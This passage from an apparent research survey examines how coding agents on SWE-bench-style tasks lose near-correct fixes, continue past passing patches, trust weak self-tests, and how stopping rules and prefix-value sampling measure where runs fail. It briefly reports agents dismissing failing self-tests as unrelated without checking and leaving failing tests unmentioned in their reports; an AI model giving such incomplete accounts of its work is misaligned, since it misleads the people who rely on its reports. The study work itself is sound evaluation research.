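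The researchers used two measures of how close an agent had come to the human fix. One is the fraction of the lines the human fix deleted that the agent also deleted at some point. The other is the fraction of the words and symbols the human fix added that the agent also wrote. If both fractions were above one half, they classed the run as Near-Correct Corrupted, meaning that the agent had come near the human fix and then overwritten or spoiled it. This group contained 97 of the 914 runs.

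In another 266 runs, the agent edited the right file at least three times without coming that close, a pattern called Confused Thrashing. For example, GPT-5 tried four times to change how Django reads two-digit years in dates. Two of the edits failed because the text it wanted to replace was no longer there. It finally submitted a change to an unrelated file.

Together, the two groups make up what the paper calls Coherence Collapse, which accounts for 39.7% of the 914 failures. In most of these runs, the agent had reached the right location but not a solution, although the paper's subtitle, which refers to agents that fail "after reaching the right code", could suggest that all of them contained one.

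The researchers compared the 97 Near-Correct Corrupted runs with the human fix more closely, one block of changed lines at a time, ignoring differences in spacing, comments and import lines. They found 5 exact matches, 25 near matches, 66 partial matches and one edit that was different.

One of the exact matches came from Qwen3-32B on a Django task. The human fix adds a length check to a text field only if the field has a maximum length. The agent wrote this fix at step 34. At step 48 it made the same change again, but replaced a larger block of text and accidentally deleted a neighbouring line that the field needed. Its final patch contained only a script for reproducing the bug.

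The five exact matches all passed the official tests. Kim and colleagues present them as evidence for an "edit-commit checkpoint", which would freeze any edit that passes the tests so the agent can't overwrite it later.

The result confirms that five failed runs had contained a solution, though any patch identical to the human fix should pass these tests. The researchers also used the human fix to find the five edits and the hidden tests to check them, neither of which an agent would have while working. They did not rerun any agent with a checkpoint. They tried to test the 25 near matches too, but could not apply the rebuilt patches reliably without line numbers. They estimate that testing after every relevant edit could multiply the number of test runs by 10 to 40.

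Comparing patches with the human fix can miss valid solutions. In 8.6% of the successful runs that Kim and colleagues examined, the agent had edited fewer than 80% of the functions in the human fix. Some of these agents fixed the bug in a different file. If an agent wrote such a solution and later destroyed it, the overlap measures would probably not record the loss, but tests on the intermediate patches would detect it.

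A wrong patch can also overlap heavily with the human fix. In the Django example, the key condition is "if self.max_length is not None". An edit that left out "not" would share almost all of its text with the human fix but do the opposite. Hidden tests can reject a near copy that doesn't work, although wrong patches sometimes pass them.

Kim and colleagues confirmed five lost solutions in 3,500 SWE-agent runs on Verified. Cim and colleagues tested every patch and found about two in 500 runs with Qwen3-Coder and 15 in 500 with Laguna. The models and scaffolds differ, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but exact matches probably account for only a small part of all lost solutions.

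Kim and colleagues also checked whether agents fail simply because runs get long. Thrashing was much more common in longer runs, as one might expect of a category that requires at least three edits. Among the 914 failures, Near-Correct Corrupted runs made up about 10% to 11% at every length, so long runs don't seem to be the main cause. However, these shares cover only failed runs, so they don't show whether an agent that has a working patch is more likely to lose it if it continues for longer.

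### Whether work after a passing patch is waste

Cim and colleagues argue that knowing when to stop is as important as writing the fix, because every further step costs money and may break working code. They also point out that once a patch passes the hidden tests, more work can't improve its score.

That last point follows from the definition of termination lag. The count starts once a patch passes, so later work can only leave the score unchanged or lower it. The benefits of checking come earlier in the run. In 52% of Laguna's Multilingual runs that reached a passing patch, the first edit did not pass, and the agent found a passing patch by continuing to work. An agent that always submitted its first edit would have no termination lag in the other 48% of those runs, but it would fail the 52%.

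The agent can't tell which of these situations it is in, and its own tests help only partly, so it is reasonable to run a few more checks. Yang and colleagues found that the hidden tests failed in about 30% of the runs in which the agent had seen its own tests pass. Even when Qwen3.6-27B ran the file or module that the hidden tests belong to, 28% of the patches were wrong.

Those checks don't necessarily lead to a better patch. Among mini-SWE-agent runs with a passing self-test, 25% to 34% had a failing patch at that point, but the agent later fixed it in only 2% to 6%. In the other runs with a failing patch, the agent kept working and still submitted a wrong patch.

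The same model made better use of the time in SWE-agent. Across 386 runs, it turned 24 failing patches into passing ones and broke only 3 between the first passing self-test and the end of the run. In mini-SWE-agent, however, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a net loss of about one passing patch for every five runs in which the patch changed after a passing self-test. The value of further work therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold, and can't be judged from a long lag alone.

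Yang and colleagues also asked Qwen3.6-27B whether to submit when it first passed a self-test. It agreed in only 6% to 7% of 439 cases, and mostly ignored the question and issued another verification command. In 61% to 72% of the cases where it continued, the patch already passed the hidden tests. Continuing was justified for the other patches, but the agent did so almost regardless of the evidence, which suggests a habit more than a judgement about each patch.

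Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) found much larger gains from later work on command-line tasks. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, they ran ten models three times each on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench 2.1. Three language models judged when the agent first had a complete candidate solution, and the researchers then replayed the run up to that point and graded the result. On average, 31.9% of the first candidates were correct, compared with 57.3% of the final solutions. Candidates in which the agent's own checks found no error were correct only 51.5% of the time.

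These figures show how much an agent could lose by submitting its first complete attempt. They don't contradict the finding that agents continue for too long after a passing patch, because Luo and colleagues start counting much earlier. In one of their examples, the agent has written a mathematical proof but hasn't yet tried to compile it. The compiler then reports an error and the agent repairs the proof, which few people would call waste. The agents' checking still exposed only 61.4% of the wrong candidates, and the agents repaired only 49.4% of those.

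Waste can also be defined by what the agent can see. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) has categories for deliberating after the last edit and a fully passing test, and for checking a settled fact again without new evidence, among others. Under this definition, running a new edge case after the tests pass is not waste, but rerunning the same test on unchanged code usually is. This is closer to what we would expect of a careful programmer, though someone still has to judge which facts were settled. Cim and colleagues' categories can't distinguish a repeated test from a new one, because they count both as verification.

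Some designers add more checking. After the agent submits, *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) prompts it up to three times to assume the fix is wrong and try to break it. Agents can also stop too early, as Lyu and colleagues found on the atlas task, although that task involves rebuilding a whole program, which leaves much more to check than a small bug fix does.

An agent's later steps may also improve things that the hidden tests don't measure. The agent might simplify the code, write a regression test for the maintainers or handle an input that the hidden tests leave out. Removing scratch files is useful too, and every run needs a step to submit. Neither Cim and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues measured readability or maintainability, so we don't know how often the later steps have these benefits.

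Termination lag is therefore best read as an upper limit on wasted steps, at least for the benchmark score. GPT-6 Luna's median lag is six steps, which leaves little to cut because the agent needs some of them to run a test, review its changes and submit. Laguna's median lag of 56 or 57 steps is harder to justify, and more than a quarter of those steps went on further exploration.

### Causes, alternatives and the steps before the first edit

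A recording can show which edit broke a passing patch, but not why the agent made it. The agent may have misread a test result, tried to tidy the code or forgotten what it had already done. Kim and colleagues attribute the loss of near-correct fixes to "overconfident refinement", but this is their interpretation of the logs. In the Django example, we can see that the second edit deleted a necessary line, but not why the model repeated a change it had already made. To test an explanation, researchers would have to change the suspected cause, for example by hiding a misleading test result, and rerun the agent.

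Researchers also can't learn much from recordings about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, unless the only change is submitting earlier. If a patch passed at step 20, submitting it then would have earned full credit. Any other choice, such as running one more test before the harmful edit, would have led to new model responses that the recording doesn't contain. Researchers can study those responses only by restarting the agent from that point, preferably several times.

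Finally, test results can't separate good steps from bad ones before the first edit. The code hasn't changed yet, so the hidden tests give the same result whether the agent has just found the cause of the bug or is searching in the wrong part of the project. In Qwen3-Coder's runs on Verified, this period lasts about 30 steps.

The comparison with the human fix is more useful here because it covers reading as well as editing. In 19.3% of the SWE-agent failures on Verified, the agent opened fewer than half of the files that needed changing. Across the three scaffolds, agents opened roughly 8 to 12 files for each file the human fix changed. But some of that reading may have been necessary, since a programmer often has to see how other code uses a function before changing it.

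Kim and colleagues tried to allow for this by adding the functions that directly call the changed ones or that the changed ones call, along with the files containing them. The list of relevant files grew almost twelvefold. Agents opened 29% of the longer list on average, compared with 76% of the original, and nearly all failures now looked like failures to find the right files. The original list leaves out files that may have helped the agent, while the longer one includes many that it had no need to open.

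## Stopping early or submitting an earlier patch

Submitting earlier is the only change to a run that researchers can evaluate from a recording alone, because step-level scoring has already tested each earlier patch. Yang and colleagues use these results to compare rules for ending a run, without having to call the model again. They call this method anytime evaluation.

### Which rules a recording can test

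A stopping or submission rule determines when to end the run and which patch to submit. Yang and colleagues study three main rules based on the agent's self-tests, which they detect by looking for common test commands such as pytest. The first-pass rule submits the current patch as soon as a self-test passes. The twice-passed rule submits a patch once the tests have passed on it twice. The last-pass rule lets the run finish, but if the agent changed its patch after the last passing self-test, it submits the patch that passed that test.

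The comparison is exact as long as the rule doesn't change anything before it acts. Until then, the agent receives the same inputs as it would without the rule, so its commands, patches and costs have the same probabilities. The rule must also rely only on what the agent has seen so far, and the recording must accurately preserve the outputs, patches and token counts, which replay doesn't guarantee. A different prompt, a question asked halfway through the run or a fine-tuned model would change the agent's later responses, so researchers can test those only with new runs.

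In the earlier 12-step example, the agent ran its own tests at step 5, when its patch was still incomplete, and at step 7, when it had a passing patch. Suppose the self-tests failed at step 5 and passed at step 7. The first-pass rule would submit at step 7, save 48% of the cost (with the discount for cached tokens) and get full credit. If the self-tests were too weak to detect the missing part of the fix, they would pass at step 5, and the rule would save 65% of the cost but submit a wrong patch. The twice-passed rule would avoid this mistake, because the agent changed its patch between the two test runs, but its condition might never be met, and it would then save nothing.

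Using the same runs for both sides of the comparison also makes the result much more precise, because agents are inconsistent. When Qwen3.6-27B failed a task, a second independent run succeeded 16% of the time. Differences like these can hide a rule's effect if researchers compare runs that used the rule with separate runs that didn't. When they apply the rule to the same recorded runs, the verdict can differ only in runs where the rule fired and the agent changed its patch afterward.

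Yang and colleagues calculate that an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point change in the resolve rate requires 56 tasks when the comparison uses the same runs and about 1,184 when it uses separate runs. SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks. The first figure is for the twice-passed rule and the second is for a fine-tuned agent compared with the original, so they aren't perfectly matched. But for the twice-passed rule alone, using the same runs was still equivalent to having 4 to 60 times as many tasks at the same budget. It helped least in SWE-agent, where the rule changed more outcomes.

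Even with pairing, researchers could choose a rule because it happens to suit the recorded runs. They therefore designed their rules on 712 runs and tested them on others.

### How much stopping could save

All eight models in the study ran in mini-SWE-agent, and the main one, Qwen3.6-27B, also ran in SWE-agent. In mini-SWE-agent, a self-test passed in 60% of this model's runs, and 42% of the cost of those runs came afterward. In SWE-agent, a self-test passed in 90% of its runs, and 66% of the cost of those runs came afterward.

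No rule could save all of that without losing the repairs that agents make late in a run. Yang and colleagues calculate hindsight bounds on how much stopping could save, using the hidden tests to choose the best stopping point in each run. An agent can't see those tests, so nobody could deploy such a policy.

One upper bound on savings assumes that a run can stop only when a self-test passes. Each run stops at the earliest such point where the patch also passes the hidden tests. If there is no such point, the bound uses the cheapest option, since the run would fail anyway. Stopping this way never lowers the resolve rate. For Qwen3.6-27B, it could save at most 57% of the cost in SWE-agent and 25% in mini-SWE-agent. For the other models, all in mini-SWE-agent, the bound was between 17% and 19% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, 8% for Qwen3.5-9B, and no more than 5% for the remaining four.

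Runs by those four rarely included a recognised test pass. Qwen3-Coder, for example, issued only 34 recognisable test commands in 230 runs and mostly checked its fixes with its own scripts. A rule that depends on the repository's tests passing would rarely trigger in such runs.

A looser bound allows stopping after any command and assumes that a run that never reaches a passing patch stops after its first command. This could save 73% to 90% of the cost. For Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent, the saving is 75%, with 39 points from ending successful runs as soon as the patch passes and 36 from abandoning the 30% of runs that never succeed. Cim and colleagues found a similar bound, with a median of 35% to 60% of steps coming after the first passing patch, but it covers only solved runs and counts steps instead of cost.

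### Stopping after two passing self-tests

Rules that can be used in practice achieve part of what these bounds allow. The table shows how much the twice-passed rule saved and how it changed the resolve rate, compared with letting the same runs finish. The costs assume a 90% discount for cached tokens.

| Model and scaffold | Tasks | Runs | Cost saved | Change in resolve rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
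| Qwen3.6-27B, mini-SWE-agent | 115 new tasks, Django and SymPy | 230 | 23.1% | −1.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, mini-SWE-agent | 78 tasks, seven other projects | 156 | 17.6% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, mini-SWE-agent | Replication: new runs on both sets | 386 | 22.8% | −1.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SWE-agent | Both sets | 386 | 54.2% | −2.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent | The 115 Django and SymPy tasks | 229 | 13.5% | +0.9 |

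Yang and colleagues preregistered the replication by writing down the test and its thresholds before the runs, though in dated internal records instead of a public registry. They required the saving to be clearly above 10%, which it was, and the 95% confidence interval for the change in resolve rate to stay above −2 points. The estimated change was −1.0 points, but the interval extends below −2. The replication therefore doesn't establish non-inferiority, which would mean that any loss is smaller than the margin chosen in advance. It also reused the earlier tasks, so it confirms that the saving is repeatable on those tasks but is weaker evidence about other tasks.

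Stopping at the first pass saved more, 24% to 31% for Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent, but lost up to 3.9 points. In SWE-agent, waiting for a fourth pass saved 35% on one set of tasks and 32% on the other, with changes of 0.0 and −0.6 points respectively. Waiting for each additional pass there, up to the fourth, recovered 0.6 to 2.6 points and cost the equivalent of 0.8 to 8.4 million uncached input tokens per extra solved task.

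Simpler and more elaborate alternatives both did worse. Yang and colleagues tested a step limit set at the 75th percentile of normal run lengths, which ignores whether the patch works. It saved 13% to 21% but lost 8 to 16 points if the interrupted runs counted as failures, and up to 4.3 points if each submitted its current patch. They also had a fresh copy of the model judge whether to submit, based only on the issue, the patch and the passing test's output. This saved 14.0%, compared with 20.8% for the twice-passed rule on the same runs. Both lost 0.5 points under the scoring used at the time. The model's verdicts were too cautious, with 160 of 272 patches that already passed the hidden tests sent back for more work.

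### How far to trust a passing self-test

All of these rules rely on self-tests, but the hidden tests failed in about 30% of the runs where Yang and colleagues detected a passing self-test. Running the right tests helps only a little. The failure rate was 28% when the agent ran the file or module that contains the hidden tests, and 40% when it ran other tests from the repository or only its own script.

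Passing self-tests can be a far less reliable sign of correct code when an agent builds on its own earlier mistakes. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten recent agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, extend a software feature in several stages. The agent's last self-test passed in 73.8% of stages. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the hidden fail-to-pass tests, barely more than the 50.4% of all stages that did.

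That average combines two very different rates. A passing self-test was right about 71% of the time after a stage that had passed, close to the 70% in the study by Yang and colleagues, but only 24.5% of the time after a stage that had failed. In most of the cases after a failed stage, the agent hadn't noticed the earlier error, so it had no reason to test for it.

The agents in *FeatureArc* didn't pay much attention to failing self-tests either. 367 stages ended with a failing self-test, and in 321 of them the agent attributed the failure to an unrelated or existing problem. It had confirmed this by running the same test on the stage's starting code in only 23 of those 321. Some of these dismissals were probably justified, since 45.2% of the stages with a failing self-test passed the hidden tests.

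In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, 59% of ten models' failures on requests followed a clean local test run, with individual models ranging from 47% to 77%. This figure doesn't give the chance that a clean result is wrong, because it covers only failed requests. In at least 43 of 300 failed requests examined in more detail, the agent's own test output had listed a test that later failed in grading, and the agent never reported fixing it.

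Many self-tests are weak because they don't check anything. An assertion is a statement that makes a test fail if a condition is false. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* found that all five models it analysed put more print statements than assertions in their test files. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, the median test written by a 30-billion-parameter model had no assertions before training, so it could fail only if the program crashed.

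Even a test with assertions can be based on the same misunderstanding as the patch. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* therefore ran each test with and without the patch, and gave no credit to tests that passed both times. A search procedure that included this check resolved 52.8% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 46.8% for a baseline that took eight attempts per task and about twice as many steps. The procedure also directed the agent to different parts of the code, so the check alone may not explain the gain.

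### Why the same rule affects agents differently

A false pass costs a solution only if the agent would later have repaired the patch. In the 712 runs that Yang and colleagues used to design their rules, the first-pass rule fired 414 times:

| Patch when the rule fired | Patch at the end of the run | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | 278 |
| Fails | Fails | 122 |
| Fails | Passes | 3 |
| Passes | Fails | 11 |

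The self-test was wrong in 125 of these runs, but stopping lost a solution in only 3 of them. Stopping also saved 11 patches that failed at the end of the run. These counts predate the correction for staged edits described earlier, so the 11 may include runs in which the fix was still in the repository.

Yang and colleagues turn this into a formula. For each run, they take the verdict on the final patch minus the verdict on the patch the rule would have submitted, counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. The difference is zero if the rule never fired, and also if it fired but the agent didn't change the patch afterward. Only the remaining runs affect the average, so:

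change in resolve rate = −r × u × δ

Here r is the share of runs in which the rule fires, and u is the share of those runs in which the final patch differs from the patch at the stop. The net repair per change, δ, is the average difference in verdict among the runs whose patch changed. It is positive if later work repairs more patches than it breaks. The formula has a minus sign because stopping gives up that later work.

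For the twice-passed rule in SWE-agent, u = 0.40, δ = 0.08 and the loss was 2.8 percentage points. This gives r = 0.028 / (0.40 × 0.08), or about 0.88, which matches the reported firing rate of 88%. In 1,000 runs, the rule would fire in 880, the agent would have changed its patch later in 352 of those, and stopping would lose a net 28 solutions.

In mini-SWE-agent, the same model had almost the same net repair, 0.07, but it changed its patch in only 10% of stopped runs, and the loss was 0.3 points. Yang and colleagues attribute the contrast between the scaffolds to this difference in u. The formula implies that r also differed, since the rounded mini-SWE-agent figures give roughly 0.4. The agent's later changes were therefore about equally useful in both scaffolds, but the rule cut off many more of them in SWE-agent.

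DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke more patches than it repaired after a passing self-test, so its δ is negative (−0.18 for the twice-passed rule and −0.20 for the first-pass rule). This makes the expression positive, and stopping raised the resolve rate by 0.9 and 1.7 points respectively. These gains are small, about two and four runs out of 229, and a few different outcomes could have turned them into losses. The last-pass rule also raised this model's resolve rate by 2.6 points, compared with 0.3 for Qwen3.6-27B in the replication.

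Whether stopping early helps or hurts can also depend on what counts as a passing test. To include models that check their work with their own scripts, the researchers tried submitting the patch as soon as a Python script ran without an error. This raised Gemma-4-26B's score by 2.2 points and saved 12.2%, because many of its runs otherwise end at the step limit or run out of context. The same rule lowered Qwen3.6-27B's score by 8.7 points.

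The formula is useful in practice because a developer can measure r, u and the cost saving from ordinary runs, and needs hidden tests only for δ. Yang and colleagues used δ from other models to predict the loss for a new one. The average error for the first-pass rule was 0.65 points, compared with 1.05 for the best simple alternative, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The prediction failed for DeepSeek because its δ has the opposite sign.

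### Ending runs that are likely to fail

The rules above are meant to detect success. The other large part of the hindsight bound comes from abandoning runs that will never succeed, which requires predicting failure. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trains small language models to do this, using completed runs and their final verdicts. At step 5 and every three steps after that, the models read the agent's three most recent actions with their outputs and estimate the chance of failure. The paper also evaluates its method by replaying recorded runs, and counts against it both the monitoring and the successful runs it ended by mistake.

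On SWE-bench Verified runs by GPT-5.6 Luna, this monitor lowered the cost per solved task by 4.5%. It kept 99% of the successful runs but caught only 5% of the failing ones. On harder and more expensive SWE-bench Pro tasks, it lowered the cost per solved task by 24.2% but kept only 72.2% of the successes. That trade-off might suit a team with a fixed budget and a long list of bugs, but probably not one that needs a particular bug fixed.

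Using a large model as the monitor usually raised the cost per solved task. Three GPT models acting as judges raised it by 8% to 117% on Verified. Claude Opus 5 was the best of all the monitors at telling failing runs from successful ones, but its fees raised the cost per solved task by 35%.

*EET* (2026) describes a system that uses experience from past runs to decide when to end new ones. The paper reports larger savings, at 19% to 55% of the cost, with a loss in resolve rate of at most 0.2%. Yang and colleagues did not test this system or the *StopLoss* monitor on their runs, so neither can be compared directly with the twice-passed rule.

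### Teaching an agent to stop

An external stopping rule requires a change to the scaffold. Yang and colleagues also tried to get the model to stop on its own. Replacing the prompt's instruction to test edge cases with one to submit once the relevant tests pass saved only 8.4%. Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers took Qwen3.6-27B's own runs on 115 tasks and cut them at the point where its tests had passed twice on one patch, which gave 215 examples in which the correct next action was to submit. They added 896 examples from earlier in the runs, in which the agent's actual next action was treated as correct.

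Fine-tuning changes an agent's behavior from the first step, so evaluating the fine-tuned agents required new runs. Six agents, each trained with a different random seed, cut costs by an average of 30.0% on 256 other tasks, without any external rule. The resolve rate changed by an average of −1.2 points, ranging from −3.1 to +1.2 across seeds, which again did not establish non-inferiority. The change was −0.3 points on new tasks from Django and SymPy, the source of all the training tasks, and −3.3 points on tasks from seven other projects.

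Control experiments suggest that the agents learned to respond to passing tests. Fine-tuning on the same runs without the stopping examples saved nothing. Fine-tuning with the stopping examples placed at random earlier points made the agent stop almost immediately, and it resolved 2.2% of tasks.

Training on labels based on the hidden tests did no better, although those labels mark the right moment to stop more accurately. It saved another 8.1% compared with training on the twice-passed rule, but the agent's resolve rate was 3.7 points lower. The agent can't see the hidden tests, so two situations that look identical to it may have opposite labels. In SWE-agent, fine-tuning on the twice-passed rule saved 56.9% and lost 3.2 points, close to what the rule itself had lost on the original model's runs, since an agent that imitates a rule well also repeats its mistakes.

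### How often to check, and how much to test

More frequent checking doesn't necessarily lead to better patches. *SWE-Verifier* (Zou, Chennareddy et al., 2026) studied a different kind of check, in which the agent proposes several possible next actions and a model picks the best one. In a preliminary experiment on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the open model MiniMax-M2.7 both proposed five actions at each checked step and picked among them.

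| When the verifier compares actions | Steps checked | Resolve rate | Cost relative to no verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Every step | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32 |
| Every five steps | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| While the agent is fixing the code | 9% | 76.2% | 1.35 |
| While the agent is finishing up | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 |

Checking only near the end cost far less than checking every step and did at least as well, but the differences in resolve rate are too small to rank the settings firmly. Each setting with a verifier was run once per task, and a difference of 0.6 points is three tasks out of 500. The resolve rate without a verifier, averaged over three runs, had a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The costs exclude the model that decided which phase the agent was in.

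Zou and colleagues then trained a small model to decide when a comparison was worthwhile and to choose among the actions. It checked 3.4% of steps and reached a resolve rate of 77.2% at 1.09 times the cost, not counting the small model's own computing. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it raised the resolve rate from 72.6% to 74.3% at 1.13 times the cost. Neither version runs tests of its own, so these experiments show when a second opinion from a model is worth the cost, but they don't show how often researchers should run the hidden tests.

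Repeated self-review seems to achieve even less. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, the agent changed no code in 78% to 85% of the reviews it did after submitting.

The number of tests an agent writes also has little visible effect. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* compared four models' normal runs with runs in which the prompt encouraged or discouraged new test files.

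| Model and instruction | Tasks solved, normal prompt | Tasks solved, new prompt | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, write tests | 359 of 500 | 359 of 500 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, write tests | 371 of 500 | 366 of 500 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, write no tests | 317 of 500 | 304 of 500 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner, write no tests | 300 of 500 | 291 of 500 | −32.9% |

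The prompts changed the agents' behaviour. GPT-5.2 went from writing test files on 2.4% of tasks to nearly all of them. None of the differences in solved tasks was statistically significant, though Kimi K2 Thinking used about half as many input tokens. GPT-5.2 solved the same number of tasks with both prompts, but it solved 27 only with the new prompt and 27 only with the old one. This kind of variation makes comparisons between separate runs imprecise.

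Writing tests may still be useful despite these results. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 1.2, so a substantial loss remains possible. The agents could still run the repository's existing tests and short checks on the command line, so the experiment changed how many test files they wrote more than whether they tested their work.

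## Restarting agents from intermediate states

Suppose an agent has to rename a function that four files use. After it edits the first file, the pass-to-pass result falls from 40 of 40 tests to 5, because the other files still call the function by its old name. All 40 tests pass again once the agent has edited the last file. In between, the score is very low even though every edit brings the agent closer to finishing.

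A score can also rise while the agent follows a design that can't work. Suppose a parser mishandles a class of inputs, and the agent adds a special case for each input in the bug report. Two of the three fail-to-pass tests start passing. The third uses inputs that the report doesn't mention, so to pass it the agent would have to drop the special cases and rewrite the parser.

Researchers can directly measure how likely an agent is to succeed after an edit by restarting it from that point many times and counting how often it succeeds. A test result after the edit doesn't show this likelihood.

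### Prefix value

Shen and colleagues call this probability the prefix value, V. The history h_t contains the task and every action and output up to step t, and

V(h_t) = P(the agent succeeds if it continues from h_t with the steps it has left)

Before the first step, V is the agent's normal pass rate on the task. At the end of a run, it is 1 if the run passed and 0 if it failed. The drop at step t is V(h_{t−1}) − V(h_t), which is negative if the agent's chance of passing goes up. In a failed run, the drops add up to the starting pass rate, so each drop shows how much of the original chance the agent lost at that step.

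The table compares test results with V in the two examples. The values of V are invented.

| | Start | Edit 1 | Edit 2 | Edit 3 | Edit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming: pass-to-pass tests | 40 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Renaming: V | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Special cases: fail-to-pass tests | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Special cases: V | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |

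V describes what a particular agent is likely to achieve from a given state, while the test score describes only the code. V therefore also depends on the model, the remaining budget and the conversation so far, so two runs with identical code can have different values of V if one agent has settled on a wrong diagnosis. Even a passing patch doesn't guarantee a V of 1, because the agent may later break it and never fix it.

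The change in V also measures each action relative to what the agent would usually do. If an agent makes the same mistake almost every time it reaches a certain point, V is already low before the mistake and barely falls afterward.

### What it costs to measure

Shen and colleagues measured V for Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent, with a limit of 100 steps. They chose failed runs from the 21 tasks that the agent had solved in two to six of its eight attempts. It had solved most of the other tasks either every time or never, so they were of little use for learning where a run went wrong. The main study covers 47 failed runs that passed the replay checks.

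The researchers restored the files and the conversation at a chosen step, let the agent continue with a new random seed, and ran the hidden tests on what it submitted. They first ran eight continuations from every fifth step up to step 50, and from every tenth step after that. If V differed by at least 0.25 between two neighbouring points, they searched between them for the step responsible, then increased the sample to 32 continuations on each side of the largest drop. They also looked for a point of no return, the earliest step after which they could be statistically confident that V stayed below 0.15.

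Measuring V for the 47 failed runs took 15,576 continuations, or about 331 per run. Step-level scoring of the same runs would require no model calls and, if each run had three distinct patches, 141 test-suite executions. Each continuation requires running both the agent and the tests. If a continuation costs half as much as a full run, measuring V throughout one failed run costs as much as about 165 new attempts. At the $1.29 per task that Claude Opus 5 averages on the Vals AI leaderboard, that would be about $210.

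Even this much sampling usually doesn't find the exact step with the largest drop. In simulations based on the measured values, the full procedure found it 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. A version that skipped the extra continuations around the largest drop needed 147 continuations per run, but found the exact step 16% of the time.

### Where failed runs lose their chance

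In one run on Matplotlib, a plotting library, the agent had confirmed a bug in the spacing of subfigures and was reading the right class at step 5. When restarted from that step, it succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations. At step 6 it ran a harmless search command after deciding that the problem was in a different class, and none of the 32 continuations from that point succeeded. The agent didn't edit the source until step 23, so the hidden tests would have given the same result before and after step 6.

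This is typical of the study's runs. In 35 of the 47, the largest drop came at or before the first edit, and 81% of the steps with the largest drop were reads. Step-level scoring therefore starts too late to catch most of these failures, however often researchers run the tests.

In 17 runs, a single drop accounted for at least half of the total decline. In the other 30, the decline was more gradual. It would be hard to name one step as the cause of the failure on one SymPy task. V began falling from about 0.75 at step 5 and continued to fall for about twenty steps, while the agent pursued the idea that a function called cancel was producing invalid numbers. The agent had passed the point of no return by step 28, before it made its first edit at step 34.

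Some of the decline may come from the shrinking budget, since an agent at step 80 has only 20 steps left. About 31% of the continuations ended because the agent ran out of steps. Shen and colleagues repeated part of the measurement on ten runs, restoring the full budget each time, and the largest drop moved by more than three steps in four of the runs.

Research on command-line tasks also suggests that failures begin early. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,184 failed runs by seven models in three scaffolds on Terminal-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels for each run, and two people checked and finalised them. The median run had 27 steps. The error that decided the outcome came at a median of step 7, the run became unrecoverable around step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble appeared around step 16. In one run, a command to enter a repository silently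 failed at step 2. The agent built a whole website in the wrong directory and found out only at step 23, when Git reported that it wasn't in a repository.

In this study, "unrecoverable" means only that the agent didn't recover after the marked point in that one recorded run. The annotators chose the point knowing how the run ended. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that recovery may still have been possible. Shen and colleagues tested whether it was by giving the agent further attempts from the same point.

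### Human and model labels of the first mistake

Reading a log takes far fewer resources than running hundreds of continuations, so researchers often ask a person or a language model to mark the first mistake. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines this mistake as the earliest decision that was wrong given what the agent knew at the time and that led away from a solution. Two annotators agreed fairly well on the step, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The best of six language models found the annotators' step in only 26.8% of failed software engineering runs.

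Shen and colleagues gave the same instructions to GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and OpenAI o3, then measured V just before and just after each step the models marked. The models marked a step 162 times and answered "no mistake" 26 times. In 107 of the 162 cases (66%), V did not drop. In 43 cases, some of them among those 107, the marked step came after the point of no return, when V could hardly fall further. In the Matplotlib run, three of the models marked step 17, where the agent first stated its wrong diagnosis in full, and o3 marked step 49.

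The 66% figure probably includes some small losses that the measurement missed. Each side of a label had at least 16 continuations, and with exactly 16, a real fall in V from 0.55 to 0.45 would show no drop about a third of the time. Large losses were clearly rare, though. V fell by 0.2 or more at only four of the 95 distinct steps that the models labelled. The models also named the step with the largest drop in only 7 of 188 answers, but this is a harsher test because the measurement itself often misses the exact step.

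A human annotator labelled 30 of the failed runs and 10 successful ones without knowing the outcomes. V didn't drop at 5 of the 10 annotator's labels that the researchers could check. That sample is too small to compare people with models, but it suggests that people don't reliably find the drop by careful reading either.

A label can still describe a real mistake when V barely moves, because V should change little if the agent nearly always recovers from that mistake. Rahman and colleagues found that software engineering agents solved the task in 72% of the runs in which they had made a first mistake, often because a failing test or error message exposed it. Zhao and colleagues found that the agent had recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful terminal runs. Annotators also follow instructions to look for decisions that change the course of the work, which favours edits over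 the harmless-looking reads at which V most often fell. In about 43% of failed runs, Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point to mark.

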